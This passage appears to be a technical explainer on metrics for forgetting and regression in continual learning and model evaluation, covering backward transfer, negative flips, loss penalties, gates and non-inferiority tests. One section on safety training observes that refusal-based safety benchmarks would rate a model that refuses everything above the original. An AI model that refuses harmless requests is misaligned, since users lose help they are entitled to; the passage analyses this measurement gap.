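Backward transfer compares accuracy on each task at only two points, right after the task is learned and at the end of training. *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, 2018) instead defines forgetting as the best earlier accuracy on a task minus the current accuracy, averaged over the earlier tasks. In the paper's example, accuracy on the first of four tasks goes from 0.7 to 0.8, then to 0.6 and 0.5. Backward transfer gives a loss of 0.2, while the paper's measure gives 0.3, because learning the second task had temporarily raised accuracy on the first.

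With two tasks, forgetting is backward transfer with the sign reversed, so it ranks P, Q and S in the same questionable order. With more tasks, forgetting is also more sensitive to noise, because it is measured from the best earlier score, and the best of several noisy scores tends to be too high.

Chaudhry and colleagues also measure *intransigence*, the failure to learn new tasks. They train a reference model jointly on data from all tasks so far, then subtract the continual learner's accuracy on the newest task from the reference model's. If the reference model scored 0.92 on each invented task, average intransigence would be 0.02 for P, 0.27 for S and 0.37 for Q. Methods that strongly protect old knowledge usually forget less but have more trouble learning new tasks, so a developer who optimises only forgetting or only intransigence is likely to make the other worse.

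A similar measure distinguishes two methods that have about the same backward transfer. *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* (2020) compares accuracy on each newly learned task with that of a model trained on that task alone. On a set of image-classification tasks, backward transfer was −2.6% for the paper's method, FROMP, and −2.3% for EWC, an older method that resists changes to weights that earlier tasks relied on. That difference is well within the margin of error. But on new tasks, FROMP was 6.1 points more accurate than the single-task models, whereas EWC was only 0.2 points more accurate.

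A model can also become worse at learning over time. Lillo and Cheney (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Optimization*, call this "loss of plasticity" and test for it by returning to earlier tasks and measuring how quickly the learner recovers. Of two models with identical accuracy matrices, one may regain a forgotten skill after a little practice while the other has to relearn it almost from scratch.

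### Gains on some old tasks hide losses on others

Backward transfer is an arithmetic mean, so gains and losses on different old tasks cancel. Suppose accuracy on four old tasks changes by +0.20, +0.10, −0.05 and −0.25. Backward transfer is then zero, the same as if nothing had changed.

*Don't forget, there is more than forgetting* (Díaz-Rodríguez, Filliat and colleagues, 2018) splits backward transfer into a positive part and a score called *remembering*, which equals 1 minus any net loss. It makes the split after averaging, so in the example above the positive part is 0 and remembering is a perfect 1, although one task has lost 0.25.

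The repair is to split the changes before averaging them. If dⱼ is the change on old task j:

- average gain = (1/(T − 1)) × Σⱼ max(dⱼ, 0)
- average loss = (1/(T − 1)) × Σⱼ max(−dⱼ, 0)

The average gain and average loss are both 0.075 in the example. Subtracting the loss from the gain gives backward transfer again, so the split helps only if the evaluator reports both parts or gives losses more weight. The average loss is also the same whether one task fell by 0.30 or four each fell by 0.075, so the evaluator should report the largest loss too. Within each task, gains on some test items can still hide losses on others.

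Noise creates apparent gains and losses even when nothing has changed. If each test has 200 new items and true accuracy stays at 0.80, the measured change has a standard deviation of 0.04, and the average gain and average loss will each be about 0.016. Using the same test items both times usually makes these apparent changes smaller.

Researchers still use the version that splits after averaging. *FreeMOCA* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2026) applies it to models that learn to recognise new families of malware. On Android malware, a method called CLeWI has a backward transfer of +0.0144 and therefore a perfect remembering score, but the same table lists forgetting of 0.0589. The table's forgetting figures don't always fit its backward-transfer figures, so the exact amount of forgetting is doubtful. Still, under this definition a method can have a perfect remembering score and get worse at individual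 tasks.

Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues also combine accuracy, remembering and five other criteria, including storage and computation use, into one score. With equal weights, ordinary training without protection against forgetting scored 0.5140, and retraining from scratch on all the data so far, which they treat as a sort of upper bound, scored 0.5128. Ordinary training had an average accuracy of only 0.38, compared with 0.72 for retraining, but it made up the difference by using less storage and computation. Under a second set of weights, with 0.4 on accuracy, retraining scored 0.62 and ordinary training 0.55.

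### The same name with opposite signs

In the original definition, negative backward transfer means forgetting. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) follow this convention in *Multi-Head Attention as a Source of Catastrophic Forgetting in MoE Transformers*. They trained language models on TRACE, a sequence of eight tasks that includes science questions and code completion. On a small Qwen3 model, their method forgot less than a similar method called LoRAMoE, with a backward transfer of −4.5% compared with −11.2%.

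Atmuri and colleagues use the opposite sign. They measure prediction error in bits per byte, where lower is better, and subtract the earlier error from the later one. Their +0.24 therefore means forgetting, though it would be a large improvement under the original definition. They explain the convention because they had mixed up the sign during the project. If a paper doesn't explain its convention, a reader can often infer it from the result for training without protection against forgetting, which usually causes the most forgetting.

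The CMP model had a backward transfer of +0.15 on five text domains, compared with +2.25 for a Transformer trained with a version of EWC, where a positive value means that error on earlier domains increased. But CMP was much less accurate than the Transformer on a single domain, with an error of 3.1 to 3.3 bits per byte. The Transformer would have needed to start about 2.1 bits lower, at around 1.1, to finish level with CMP on the earlier domains. CMP may therefore have the better final scores on those domains, but its low forgetting alone can't establish that.

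Definitions of forward transfer also vary. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato measure it before the model trains on the new task, whereas *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* measures it afterwards. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues also measure it beforehand but don't subtract the accuracy of an untrained network. All five of their methods scored exactly 0.1, about the accuracy of guessing among ten classes, so the original formula would put them near zero.

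### Task order and drops during training

In a sequence of T tasks, T − 1 later tasks can reduce performance on the first, only one can reduce performance on the second-to-last, and backward transfer leaves out the last task. A developer can therefore improve the score by putting the most fragile task at the end. Training on similar tasks in a row may also cause less forgetting than alternating between very different ones.

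Atmuri and colleagues tested CMP on five domains in three of the 120 possible orders and reported backward transfer of +0.24, +0.33 and +0.44, where higher is worse. The +0.24 matches a result from their 15-domain experiment to four decimal places, so it may not be comparable with the other two, which still differ by a third. Chen, Huang and colleagues also tried three orders. In one of them, backward transfer was −18.3% for LoRAMoE and −9.6% for their own method, both much worse than in the main experiment on the small model. Their method won in all three orders, which is better evidence than a single sequence, but the size of its advantage depends on the order.

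End-of-task tests also miss changes in accuracy during training. Accuracy on an old task might fall from 0.80 to 0.30 soon after the model starts on a new one, then recover to 0.78 by the end, and backward transfer would show a loss of only 0.02. The drop matters if people use the model while it is learning, or if the developer stops training early. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato suggest testing more often, even after every training example, and adding a row to the matrix each time.

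*Efficient Continual Learning in Language Models via Thalamically Routed Cortical Columns* (Khadangi, 2026) tests language models at intervals on all the tasks they have seen so far and adds up the forgetting over the whole run. The models train on web text, then Wikipedia articles, then solutions to school maths problems. Removing the memory and routing components from Khadangi's model improved some final scores, especially on the last task, but increased cumulative forgetting. A developer looking only at final scores could therefore choose a version that retained earlier tasks less well during training.

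### Safety training as the later task

Developers usually train a language model for general ability first and for safety later, so in continual-learning terms, general ability is the old task and safety is the new one. The matrix needs only two rows, one for scores before safety training and one for scores after. Backward transfer is the average change on the general benchmarks. AI researchers call the general ability a model loses through safety training the *alignment tax*, which is backward transfer with its sign reversed.

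Weak initial learning matters less here because a developer can start every method from the same trained model. But "general ability" covers everything the model could do before, and the score includes only the abilities that someone tests.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, tested this approach on Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They used 10,000 safety examples in which the desired answer was a refusal. In their longest procedure, the model first learned to imitate the refusals and then learned to prefer them to unsafe answers. They compared this plain training with four ways to preserve general ability:

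- *Merging* averages the model's weights from before and after safety training.
- *LoRA* trains only a small set of added weights.
- *General data* mixes 10,000 ordinary examples into the training.
- *OGPSA*, their own method, uses 400 examples of helpful and truthful answers to estimate which changes to the weights would affect those abilities, and removes those changes from each safety update.

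They then ran four safety benchmarks and six general ones. Their summary score, "average gain", matches the mean relative change over all ten, the same calculation as Δm in multi-task learning. The table shows Llama's results after the longest procedure. The first two columns are average changes in percentage points, calculated from the published scores.

| | Safety (4 benchmarks) | General ability (6 benchmarks) | Published average gain |
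|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | +17.0 | −6.3 | +19.7% |
| Merging | +10.0 | −1.1 | +11.7% |
| LoRA | +17.4 | −16.6 | +15.6% |
| General data | +6.5 | −1.3 | +16.8% |
| OGPSA | +17.3 | −1.4 | +33.0% |

In the first two columns, OGPSA improves safety as much as plain training does and loses less than a quarter as much general ability. This is good evidence for the method on these benchmarks, and it doesn't depend on the summary score.

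The average gain under LoRA was positive even though scores fell on eight of the ten benchmarks. Accuracy on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, dropped from 67.28% to 16.82%. The average stayed positive mainly because the refusal rate on toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, rose from 15.8% to 80.8%, a relative gain of 411%. Without WildChat, the average would be −28%. LoRA also ranks above merging by average gain, although it lost about 15 times as much general ability.

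A low baseline also exaggerates OGPSA's lead over plain training. The original Llama answered only 1.90% of questions correctly on SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers. Plain training lowered this to 0.28%, and OGPSA raised it to 3.28%. This 3-percentage-point difference adds 15.8 points to OGPSA's lead in average gain, more than the entire lead of 13.2 points.

Even the general-ability column can hide losses. In OGPSA's average of −1.4, a 5.1-point rise on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, partly offsets a 9.6-point drop on IFEval. The original model scored 22.9% on GPQA, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the rise may not reflect better scientific knowledge. Sun and colleagues treat the individual benchmark scores as their main evidence and warn against drawing conclusions from the average alone.

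With plain training, Llama's instruction-following score on IFEval fell from 67.28% to 57.12% after the first stage and to 43.25% after the second. Its score for resisting jailbreaks rose from 56.59% to 97.27% and then to 99.87%. The second stage added only 2.6 points on jailbreaks and lowered the IFEval score by another 13.9, though it also raised the refusal rate on WildChat by 9.4 points.

OGPSA's protection depends on which reference examples it uses. In a test on Qwen with preference training alone, the SimpleQA score fell from 3.33% to 1.57% without OGPSA. With OGPSA, it fell to 1.94% using only helpfulness examples and to 3.17% using only truthfulness examples. However, using only truthfulness examples led to a lower instruction-following score than training without OGPSA.

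The most serious gap is over-refusal. All four safety benchmarks reward refusals or other safe responses to harmful or sensitive prompts, but none tests whether the model still helps with harmless requests that sound dangerous. A version of Llama that refused everything would score 100% on all four. Even if it scored zero on all six general benchmarks, its average gain would be +3.4%, so it would rank above the original model. XSTest, one of the four, includes harmless prompts designed to detect over-refusal, but Sun and colleagues used only its unsafe prompts.

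## Gains with a penalty for regressions

Splitting backward transfer into an average gain and an average loss keeps the losses visible, but it leaves the evaluator with two numbers. An evaluator who needs only one can subtract the losses at a higher rate than the gains:

score = (sum of gains over the baseline) − λ × (sum of losses below the baseline)

The constant λ (lambda) is the number of points of gain needed to offset one point of loss. With λ = 1, the formula ranks models exactly as the arithmetic mean does. Higher values increase the penalty for regressions.

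### What a given λ allows

In the invented example, method A gains 0.24 in total and loses 0.02, so it scores 0.24 − 0.02λ. The over-refusing method B scores 0.78 − 0.45λ, and C, which levels down, scores 0.12 − 0.24λ. The baseline always scores 0.

| | λ = 1 | λ = 1.5 | λ = 2 | λ = 5 | λ = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| Method B | 0.33 | 0.11 | −0.12 | −1.47 | −5.97 |
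| Method C | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.36 | −1.08 | −3.48 |

A scores higher than B once λ exceeds about 1.26, and B falls below the baseline once λ exceeds about 1.73. A stays above the baseline until λ reaches 12. Any λ between 1.73 and 12 therefore ranks A first and puts both B and C below the baseline, which none of the power means did.

The higher rate applies only below the baseline. If a method has raised honesty from a baseline of 0.60 to 0.80, it can lose that 0.20 again and offset the loss one for one with gains in another domain. Losses and gains also offset one for one between two domains that are both below the baseline, so a method that has already damaged both can damage one further to repair the other.

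Any finite λ also lets a developer offset a collapse in one domain with large enough gains in others. With λ = 2, a loss of 0.45 cancels 0.90 in gains. The three safety domains can gain at most 1.20 in total, so a method with perfect safety scores could let harmless requests fall from 0.90 to just above 0.30 and still beat the baseline. With λ = 10, the same gains would offset a loss of only 0.12. But the maximum gain grows with the number of domains. With 20 other domains that could each gain 0.40, it would be 8.0, enough to offset a loss of 0.80 even at λ = 10. A λ that works on a small benchmark may therefore be far too low for a large one.

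### How search-engine researchers chose λ

There is no standard formula for penalised gains across AI evaluation, but research on search engines has had an official one since 2013. Techniques such as automatically rewriting a user's query improve results on average and make them worse for some queries. Collins-Thompson, Bennett and colleagues (2014), in *TREC 2013 Web Track Overview*, describe a competition that scored systems on 50 queries. For each query, the organisers took the difference between the system and a baseline search engine. They then averaged the gains minus (α + 1) times the losses, so λ is α + 1. (Read literally, the printed formula would reward losses, because the loss terms are already negative. The published scores treat them as penalties.)

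The table shows the main measure for two runs that NIST scored in the same way, one from the University of Delaware and one from TU Delft. The Delaware figure comes from NIST's *Web Track results*.

| | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 6 | λ = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware | +0.166 | +0.132 | −0.004 | −0.173 |
| Delft | +0.159 | +0.089 | −0.193 | −0.546 |

The two runs have almost equal plain averages, but the differences between the columns imply an average loss per query of about 0.034 for Delaware and 0.070 for Delft, which is about twice as large.

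A high λ can make it hard to score better than an unchanged baseline. The following year the organisers used λ = 6, and *TREC 2014 Web Track Overview* (Collins-Thompson, Macdonald and colleagues, 2015) reports negative scores for all twelve runs against both official baselines. A copy of either baseline would have scored 0 against itself and beaten every entry. The choice of baseline also affected the ranking, since the run that came first against one baseline came ninth against the other.

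There seems to be no agreed value for λ. Benham, Moffat and Culpepper, in *On The Pluses and Minuses of Risk*, found values from 2 to 21 in ten papers. They suggest 2 as a reference point because psychological research found that people feel a monetary loss about twice as strongly as an equal gain. They concede that this may not hold for search results, and there is little reason to think it holds for jailbreaks. They also warn that the "plus one" invites mistakes, since a reader may well take α = 2 to mean that losses count double when they count triple.

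### Penalties that grow with the size of the loss

Like the average loss in continual learning, a linear penalty charges the same for ten losses of 0.04 as for one loss of 0.40. Squaring each loss before adding them up changes this:

score = (sum of gains) − μ × (sum of squared losses)

A now scores 0.24 − 0.0004μ and B scores 0.78 − 0.2025μ. A scores higher than B when μ is above about 2.7, and B falls below the baseline when μ is above about 3.9. A stays above the baseline until μ reaches 600, so its loss of 0.02, which could easily be noise, hardly matters.

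The drawback is that small losses are barely penalized. With μ = 5, a loss of 0.20 lowers the score as much as it would under the arithmetic mean, and a smaller loss lowers it by less. A developer could lower many strong domains by 0.05 each with little effect on the score. Ten losses of 0.04 together lower the score a tenth as much as one loss of 0.40. The right μ also depends on the units. If the evaluator switches from shares to percentages, μ must be a hundred times smaller to give the same ranking, whereas λ stays the same.

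Benham and colleagues ranked 48 search systems using the linear rule, with λ = 2, and using a cubic curve that gives little weight to small changes in either direction. The two rankings were very similar, with an overlap of 0.90 on a scale where 1 means identical. But among the eight leading systems, two went from slightly better than the baseline to slightly worse. This may be because the curve counts a loss of 1 about twice as heavily as a gain of 1, but a loss of 0.2 about four times as heavily as a gain of 0.2. The test used one collection of queries and one measure, so it is weak evidence about other benchmarks.

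A penalty can also be combined with a harmonic or geometric mean. The technical disclosure by Wang subtracts a penalty for falls below a baseline from one of these means, and adds an alarm for any domain that drops below a preset threshold. These means fall less for a loss in a strong domain than for the same loss in a weak one, and the penalty complements them by counting both losses equally. With a harmonic mean and a penalty of half the total loss, A would score 0.711, the baseline 0.655, C 0.525 and B 0.470.

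The disclosure's abstract describes a design but no test of it. The alarm would help a person who reads the report, but it would have no effect on an automated search that uses only the composite score. For the alarm to affect such a search, each domain needs a hard limit.

### Negative flips

All these penalties apply to a domain's total, so losses inside a domain can still disappear. If a new model gets 50 questions wrong that the old one got right, and gets 50 others right that the old one got wrong, the domain's score doesn't move. Researchers call the 50 lost answers *negative flips*. The *negative flip rate* is their share of all test items:

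negative flip rate = (items the old model got right and the new one gets wrong) / (all items)

The change in accuracy equals the positive flip rate minus the negative flip rate, so accuracy alone gives only the difference between the two.

*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) introduced a training method to reduce negative flips in image classifiers. In one example, two networks had the same design and training data and differed only in their random starting values. Both had 78.3% accuracy, but they differed on 10.4% of the images, which implies a negative flip rate of about 5.2%. Even replacing AlexNet, a much older and weaker network, with a modern one caused negative flips on 3% of images.

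The method trains the new model to imitate the old one's outputs, with extra weight on images the old model classified correctly. In a test with two networks of the same design, this reduced the negative flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the new network's error rate rose only from 30.29% to 30.47%. Giving those images more weight in ordinary training worked much worse. It lowered the negative flip rate only to 5.72% on the same dataset and raised it from 7.77% to 11.07% on another.

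*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (Zhang, 2026) aims to teach a model that answers questions about images to choose "none of the above" when a question has no valid answer. One existing method lowered accuracy on 5,626 ordinary questions by only 0.37 points, because the 41 wrong answers it corrected offset most of the 62 correct answers it lost.

Zhang's own method leaves the model alone and overrides its answer when a separate detector judges the question unanswerable. The override can't correct a wrong answer to an ordinary question, so all its gains come from the 5,052 unanswerable questions and all its losses from the ordinary ones. These are the counts for three settings of the detector's threshold, with the gains calculated from the published rates:

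| Setting | Unanswerable questions gained | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Default threshold | 1,896 | 298 |
| Aiming for at most 0.5% lost | 981 | 8 |
| Aiming for none lost | 369 | 0 |

If every question counts equally, the default threshold has the best penalised score for λ below about 3.2, the strictest setting has the best for λ above about 76, and the middle setting has the best in between. A developer choosing among these three only needs to judge roughly whether a lost answer is worth more than three new ones and fewer than 76. Finding the values of λ at which the best setting changes, and then asking which range seems right, is probably better than fixing λ in advance.

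### Forgetting in language models, item by item

In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) applied the same count to what language models know. They argue that facts aren't interchangeable, since remembering one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another. They define forgetting as the share of items that go from right to wrong, and backward transfer as the share that go from wrong to right. Their measure of forgetting is therefore the negative flip rate. Their backward transfer is never negative, unlike the task-level measure of the same name.

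The comparison is between nearly 30 trained models and the versions they started from, on 12 public multiple-choice benchmarks covering almost 100 subjects. In the table, a base model is one that has had only general pretraining.

| Training stage | Forgetting | Newly correct items |
|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on code or maths | Low to moderate, higher for maths models | Few |
| Instruction tuning (learning to follow requests) | Low to moderate, highest in culture and knowledge | Moderate, mostly in maths |
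| Reasoning training of a base model | Similar to instruction tuning | More, mostly in maths and logic |
| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, little data | Low | Few |
| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, much data | Minimal to high | Few to moderate |

This is less forgetting than much of the continual-learning literature suggests. However, when Qwen2.5 became a coding model, the item-level measure showed moderate forgetting, while the drop in accuracy suggested little.

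Larger models usually forgot less. For instruction tuning, the paper is inconsistent about whether larger models also gained more newly correct items. With large amounts of reasoning data, no single factor explained the results. Models trained on a broad mix of subjects did fairly well, and models trained narrowly on code forgot a lot and gained little. Merging a model with its earlier version, which some earlier studies had recommended, didn't reliably reduce forgetting. In one case the merged model repeated words and often never reached an answer.

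Some of the forgetting may be a formatting problem. Models trained on code sometimes put their answer inside a Python program, or replied with a number when the test wanted a letter. The coding models appeared to forget far more when tested with a plain chat prompt than when given worked examples first. Harmon and colleagues therefore say that their measure may reflect a failure to bring out knowledge the model still has. Whether the knowledge is lost or just not brought out may not matter much to a user who can't get the answer, but it matters to a developer deciding how to fix the problem. The "culture" category is also thin, with only two tasks, on sports and film recommendations.

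### Correcting for lucky guesses

On a multiple-choice test, a lucky guess before training can become an unlucky one afterwards, which looks like forgetting. Harmon and colleagues subtract an estimate of such flips. They assume that a model either knows the answer or guesses evenly among k options:

1. If accuracy is a, the wrong answers make up 1 − a of the test. Wrong guesses are (k − 1) times as common as lucky ones, so the share of lucky guesses is (1 − a)/(k − 1).
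2. The expected forgetting from chance is the share of lucky guesses before training times the share of wrong answers after it.
3. Adjusted forgetting is raw forgetting minus this amount, or zero if the result is negative.

The correction for newly correct items works the same way, with wrong answers before training and lucky guesses after it.

The paper's example contains an arithmetic error: it gives forgetting as about 6% after correcting for chance, but its figures yield 8%. Accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70%, with raw forgetting of 10%. Lucky guesses account for 0.20/3, or 6.7%, of items before training, and 30% of answers are wrong afterwards. Chance therefore accounts for 0.067 × 0.30, or 2%, which leaves 8%.

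The formula may also correct too little. It assumes that an item the model guessed correctly before training is no more likely than any other to be wrong afterwards. But a model that had to guess an item before training probably still has to guess it afterwards. For example, a model with 80% accuracy on a four-option test can answer 73.3% of the items without guessing. It guesses the other 26.7% and gets a quarter of those right, which is 6.7% of all items. If training changes nothing and the model guesses afresh the second time, three-quarters of the lucky guesses go wrong, which is 5% of all items. The formula subtracts only 0.067 × 0.20 = 1.3%, so the unchanged model still appears to have forgotten 3.7%. A model that tends to repeat its guesses would get fewer of these items wrong the second time.

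A more direct check is to run the old model twice and count the flips between the two runs. This doesn't require a theory of guessing, and it also captures randomness in how the model writes its answers.

### Noise counts as a loss

The same problem affects penalties on whole domains. Suppose a domain's true score hasn't changed, and the measured difference is normally distributed around zero with standard deviation σ. The expected loss, counting gains as zero, is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ, and the expected gain is the same. The two cancel under the plain mean, but with a penalty that multiplies losses by λ, the unchanged domain contributes −0.4σ × (λ − 1) on average.

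In the continual-learning example with 200 new items per test, σ was 0.04, so each unchanged domain would lower the expected score by about 0.016 at λ = 2. This bias is negligible for a benchmark with four domains but not for one with 40. A method that raises three domains by 0.08 each and leaves the other 37 unchanged has a true score of 0.24, but its expected measured score is about −0.35, well below the baseline. The bias affects competing methods about equally if they are tested on the same items, so it mostly distorts the comparison with the baseline, which is used to decide whether to ship anything.

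Squared penalties have the opposite bias at moderate values of μ. In the same domain, the expected squared loss is σ²/2 = 0.0008, so the expected penalty at μ = 5 is 0.004, while the expected gain is still 0.016. An unchanged domain therefore looks like an improvement, and small, noisy tests raise the score.

Testing both models on the same items reduces σ, because neither model can get a harder set of questions. For two models like Yan and colleagues' networks, which differed on 10.4% of images, 200 shared items would give a σ of about 2.3 points, compared with 4.1 for separate sets. Sampling several answers to each item and averaging their scores also reduces σ. If the model and the items are unchanged, all of the difference in score comes from randomness in the model's answers, so taking four samples per item instead of one halves σ.

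*Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* argues more broadly for reporting the uncertainty of aggregate scores. In search-engine research, one measure divides the penalised score by its standard error and treats results beyond ±2 as significant. By this test, none of the eight leading systems that Benham and colleagues examined differed significantly from the baseline. But dividing by the standard error doesn't remove the bias. As the number of queries grows, the standard error shrinks while the bias per query stays the same, so an unchanged system with noisy scores would eventually look significantly worse than the baseline.

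### Gain per unit of loss

A developer who doesn't want to choose λ might divide the gains by the losses instead. In the invented example, this gives 12 for A, 1.73 for B and 0.5 for C, an order that looks sensible. Each ratio is the value of λ at which that method's penalised score reaches zero.

The ratio is misleading when the loss is small. A method that gains 0.01 and loses 0.0005 has a ratio of 20 and beats A, although it has barely changed the model. With no loss at all, the ratio is undefined or infinite, so it can't distinguish a tiny improvement in one domain from a large improvement in all of them. Small losses also make the ratio sensitive to noise. If A's measured loss were 0.04 instead of 0.02, its ratio would halve to 6, and if the measured loss were zero, its ratio would be infinite.

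*SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) uses such a ratio to monitor a language model that repeatedly revises its own answers. It divides the gain in quality by a "goal drift index", which measures how far the answers have moved from the originals in meaning, wording, format and distribution. The index isn't quite a measure of lost alignment, since correcting a mistake also moves an answer away from the original.

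The recommended approach when drift is near zero is to add a small constant to the denominator, but the choice of constant then determines the ranking. If the constant is 0.01, A's ratio falls to 8, and any method that gains more than 0.08 without a loss will beat A. If the constant is 0.001, a gain of 0.012 is enough.

Another proposed version, for single rounds of revision, divides the latest change in quality by the latest change in drift. If the result is small or negative, the process is supposed to stop or go back a step. But a round that raises quality and reduces drift also has a negative ratio, so the rule would stop the process after the best kind of round. A round that lowers both quality and drift has a positive ratio and could pass.

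The published ratios are hard to reconcile with the paper's other figures. On truthfulness, the average gain was 0.026 and the average drift was 0.354, which gives a ratio of 0.07, but the published ratio is 0.60. For code, the same calculation gives 0.38, but the published ratio is 0.67. An average of ratios can differ from a ratio of averages, but the eightfold difference on truthfulness is difficult to explain that way.

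## Pass-or-fail limits on each domain

Under any finite penalty, large enough gains elsewhere can still make up for a collapse in one domain. A *gate* prevents this by disqualifying any model that falls below a limit in one domain, whatever its other scores. The usual design ranks models by one score and puts a gate on every other domain that the developer wants to protect:

maximise the main score, subject to sⱼ ≥ Lⱼ in every gated domain j

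The limit Lⱼ can be absolute, such as 0.80, or relative to the baseline. A relative limit is Lⱼ = bⱼ − tⱼ, where bⱼ is the baseline's score and tⱼ is the tolerated loss.

Suppose the developer in the invented example ranks methods by arithmetic mean but tolerates a loss of at most three points on harmless requests. The baseline scored 0.90 there, so the limit is 0.87. A passes with 0.88, while B (0.45) and C (0.66) fail, so A wins. With no tolerance, A fails too and the developer keeps the baseline. The choice of tolerance hardly matters here, because A wins at any value from 2 points to just under 45.

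An absolute limit makes sense when users need a certain level of performance, but it doesn't measure how much a model has lost. With a floor of 0.60 on harmless requests, C would pass despite losing 24 points. C would fail a relative limit, but a relative limit allows any faults the baseline already had. If the baseline had handled only 30% of harmless requests, a model that handled 27% would pass. A developer can set both kinds of limit on the same domain.

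### What a gate still allows

Above the limit, the gate has no effect, and a loss matters only if it lowers the main score. If the main score leaves out the gated domain, an automated search will accept a three-point loss there in return for any gain, however small. With 20 gated domains, it could give up three points in each, 60 in total, to gain one point on the main score. A developer who wants to limit such trades can subtract a penalty for losses from the main score and keep the gates for severe losses, or add another gate on the total loss.

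It also matters whether the limit applies to net accuracy or to lost answers. In the work on unanswerable questions, Zhang limits the negative flip rate on ordinary questions, which is the share of answers that go from right to wrong. The rival method that lost 0.37 points of accuracy would pass a 0.5% limit on accuracy loss but fail the same limit on negative flips, because its negative flip rate was 1.1%.

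Zhang's method sets its threshold as high as the limit allows on a separate calibration set, so it uses the full tolerance by design. The strictest setting guarantees no lost answers only on the calibration set. When Zhang applied it to two other models, it lost two test answers on one and four on the other. Zhang shows that if a new group of images resembles the K calibration groups, the chance of losing any answer in it is at most 1/(K + 1). With 183 calibration groups and 416 test groups, this bound allows losses in about two test groups on average, even at the "zero loss" setting.

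### Two ways to test a limit

Comparing raw scores with the limit is unreliable when tests are small. Suppose A's true loss on harmless requests is two points and the developer tests A and the baseline on 200 new items each. A will pass a three-point limit only about 63% of the time, while a model with a true loss of five points will pass about 27% of the time.

A statistical test makes the risk of error explicit, but the developer has to decide which side bears the burden of proof. Both of the common tests start from a 95% confidence interval for the change from the baseline:

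- A *deterioration test* fails the model only if the whole interval is below zero, so it requires evidence of a loss.
- A *non-inferiority test* passes the model only if the whole interval is above −m, where m is a margin fixed in advance. It requires evidence that any loss is smaller than m.

Some evaluators use a cruder version of the first test and compare the two models' separate intervals. Chen and colleagues' capability check, for example, disqualifies a model only if its 95% interval lies entirely below the base model's.

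Suppose the baseline scores 80% on 200 items and the new model scores 70% on the same items. The baseline's interval runs from about 74.5% to 85.5%, and the new model's runs from about 63.6% to 76.4%. The intervals overlap, so the ten-point fall passes. A deterioration test on the difference between the two scores would detect it, because the uncertainty of a difference is smaller than the sum of the two separate uncertainties.

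The table shows how both rules change with the number of test items when the baseline scores 80% and the two models answer different items. The non-inferiority margin is three points.

| Items per model | Separate intervals: fall needed to fail | Non-inferiority: change needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 points | +11 points |
| 200 | 12 points | +4.5 points |
| 2,000 | 3.6 points | −0.5 points |
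| 20,000 | 1.1 points | −2.2 points |

The separate-intervals rule becomes more lenient as the test shrinks, and with 50 items it passes almost any model. This gives developers a reason to use smaller tests. A non-inferiority rule reverses that incentive, because a small test fails even a model that is slightly better than the baseline.

The stricter test is expensive. The standard formula for the number of items per model is

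n = 2σ² × (z₁ + z₂)² / m²

where σ² is the variance of a single answer, here 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The constants are z₁ = 1.96 for a 95% interval and z₂ = 0.84 for an 80% chance that an unchanged model passes. With a three-point margin, n is about 2,800. Halving the margin quadruples it. Testing both models on the same items helps a lot. If they disagree on about a tenth of the items, like the image classifiers that Yan and colleagues compared, about 900 shared items are enough.

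It is much harder for a model to pass when its true loss is close to the margin. If A's true loss is two points and the margin is three, the developer would need about 15,000 items per model to give A an 80% chance of passing. In practice A would probably fail, and the developer would have to ask whether they really meant to set the margin at three points. If the margin is zero, showing non-inferiority requires showing an improvement, so the model has to be demonstrably better in every gated domain.

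### Guardrails in online experiments

Much of the theory comes from technology companies, which run A/B tests: they show a product change to a random group of users and compare that group with everyone else. The measures that must not get worse are called guardrail metrics. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) sets out the rule used at Spotify. Its example is a change meant to increase music listening time, with podcast listening as a guardrail so that music doesn't grow by taking time away from podcasts.

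Spotify's rule recommends releasing a change only if all of these hold:

- at least one target metric is significantly better;
- every guardrail passes a non-inferiority test;
- no metric of either kind, and no additional metric such as the share of users with a crash, is significantly worse;
- checks on the experiment itself, such as whether users were split in the intended proportions, find no fault.

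The second and third conditions are both useful because a result can pass either one and fail the other. If podcast listening fell by 1.5%, give or take 0.5%, it would pass a non-inferiority test with a 3% margin but fail the deterioration test. If the uncertainty were 4% instead, the same fall would pass the deterioration test but fail the non-inferiority test.

The main alternative in this field is an "overall evaluation criterion", which serves as a composite score and is often a weighted sum of several outcomes. Schultzberg and colleagues object that developing a good one usually takes long research and agreement across the company, and that a single criterion may not be enough for a large company with a diverse business. They add that such criteria usually leave out measures that don't need to improve but shouldn't get worse, so a company with one may still need guardrails.

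### The cost of many gates

Each added limit raises the chance of rejecting a good model. A deterioration test based on a 95% interval wrongly flags an unchanged model 2.5% of the time. With ten independent tests, an unchanged model passes all of them with probability 0.975¹⁰, or 78%. With 40 tests, that falls to 36%. Scores in different domains often rise and fall together, so the true pass rates are somewhat higher.

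One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the false-alarm rate by the number of gates. At 0.25% per gate, an unchanged model passes all ten 97.5% of the time. But each gate is then more lenient, and with 200 items per model, a score must drop about 11 points to fail instead of about 8. The separate-intervals rule makes gates similarly lenient, though no one chose this, because its false-alarm rate for a single gate is only about 0.3%.

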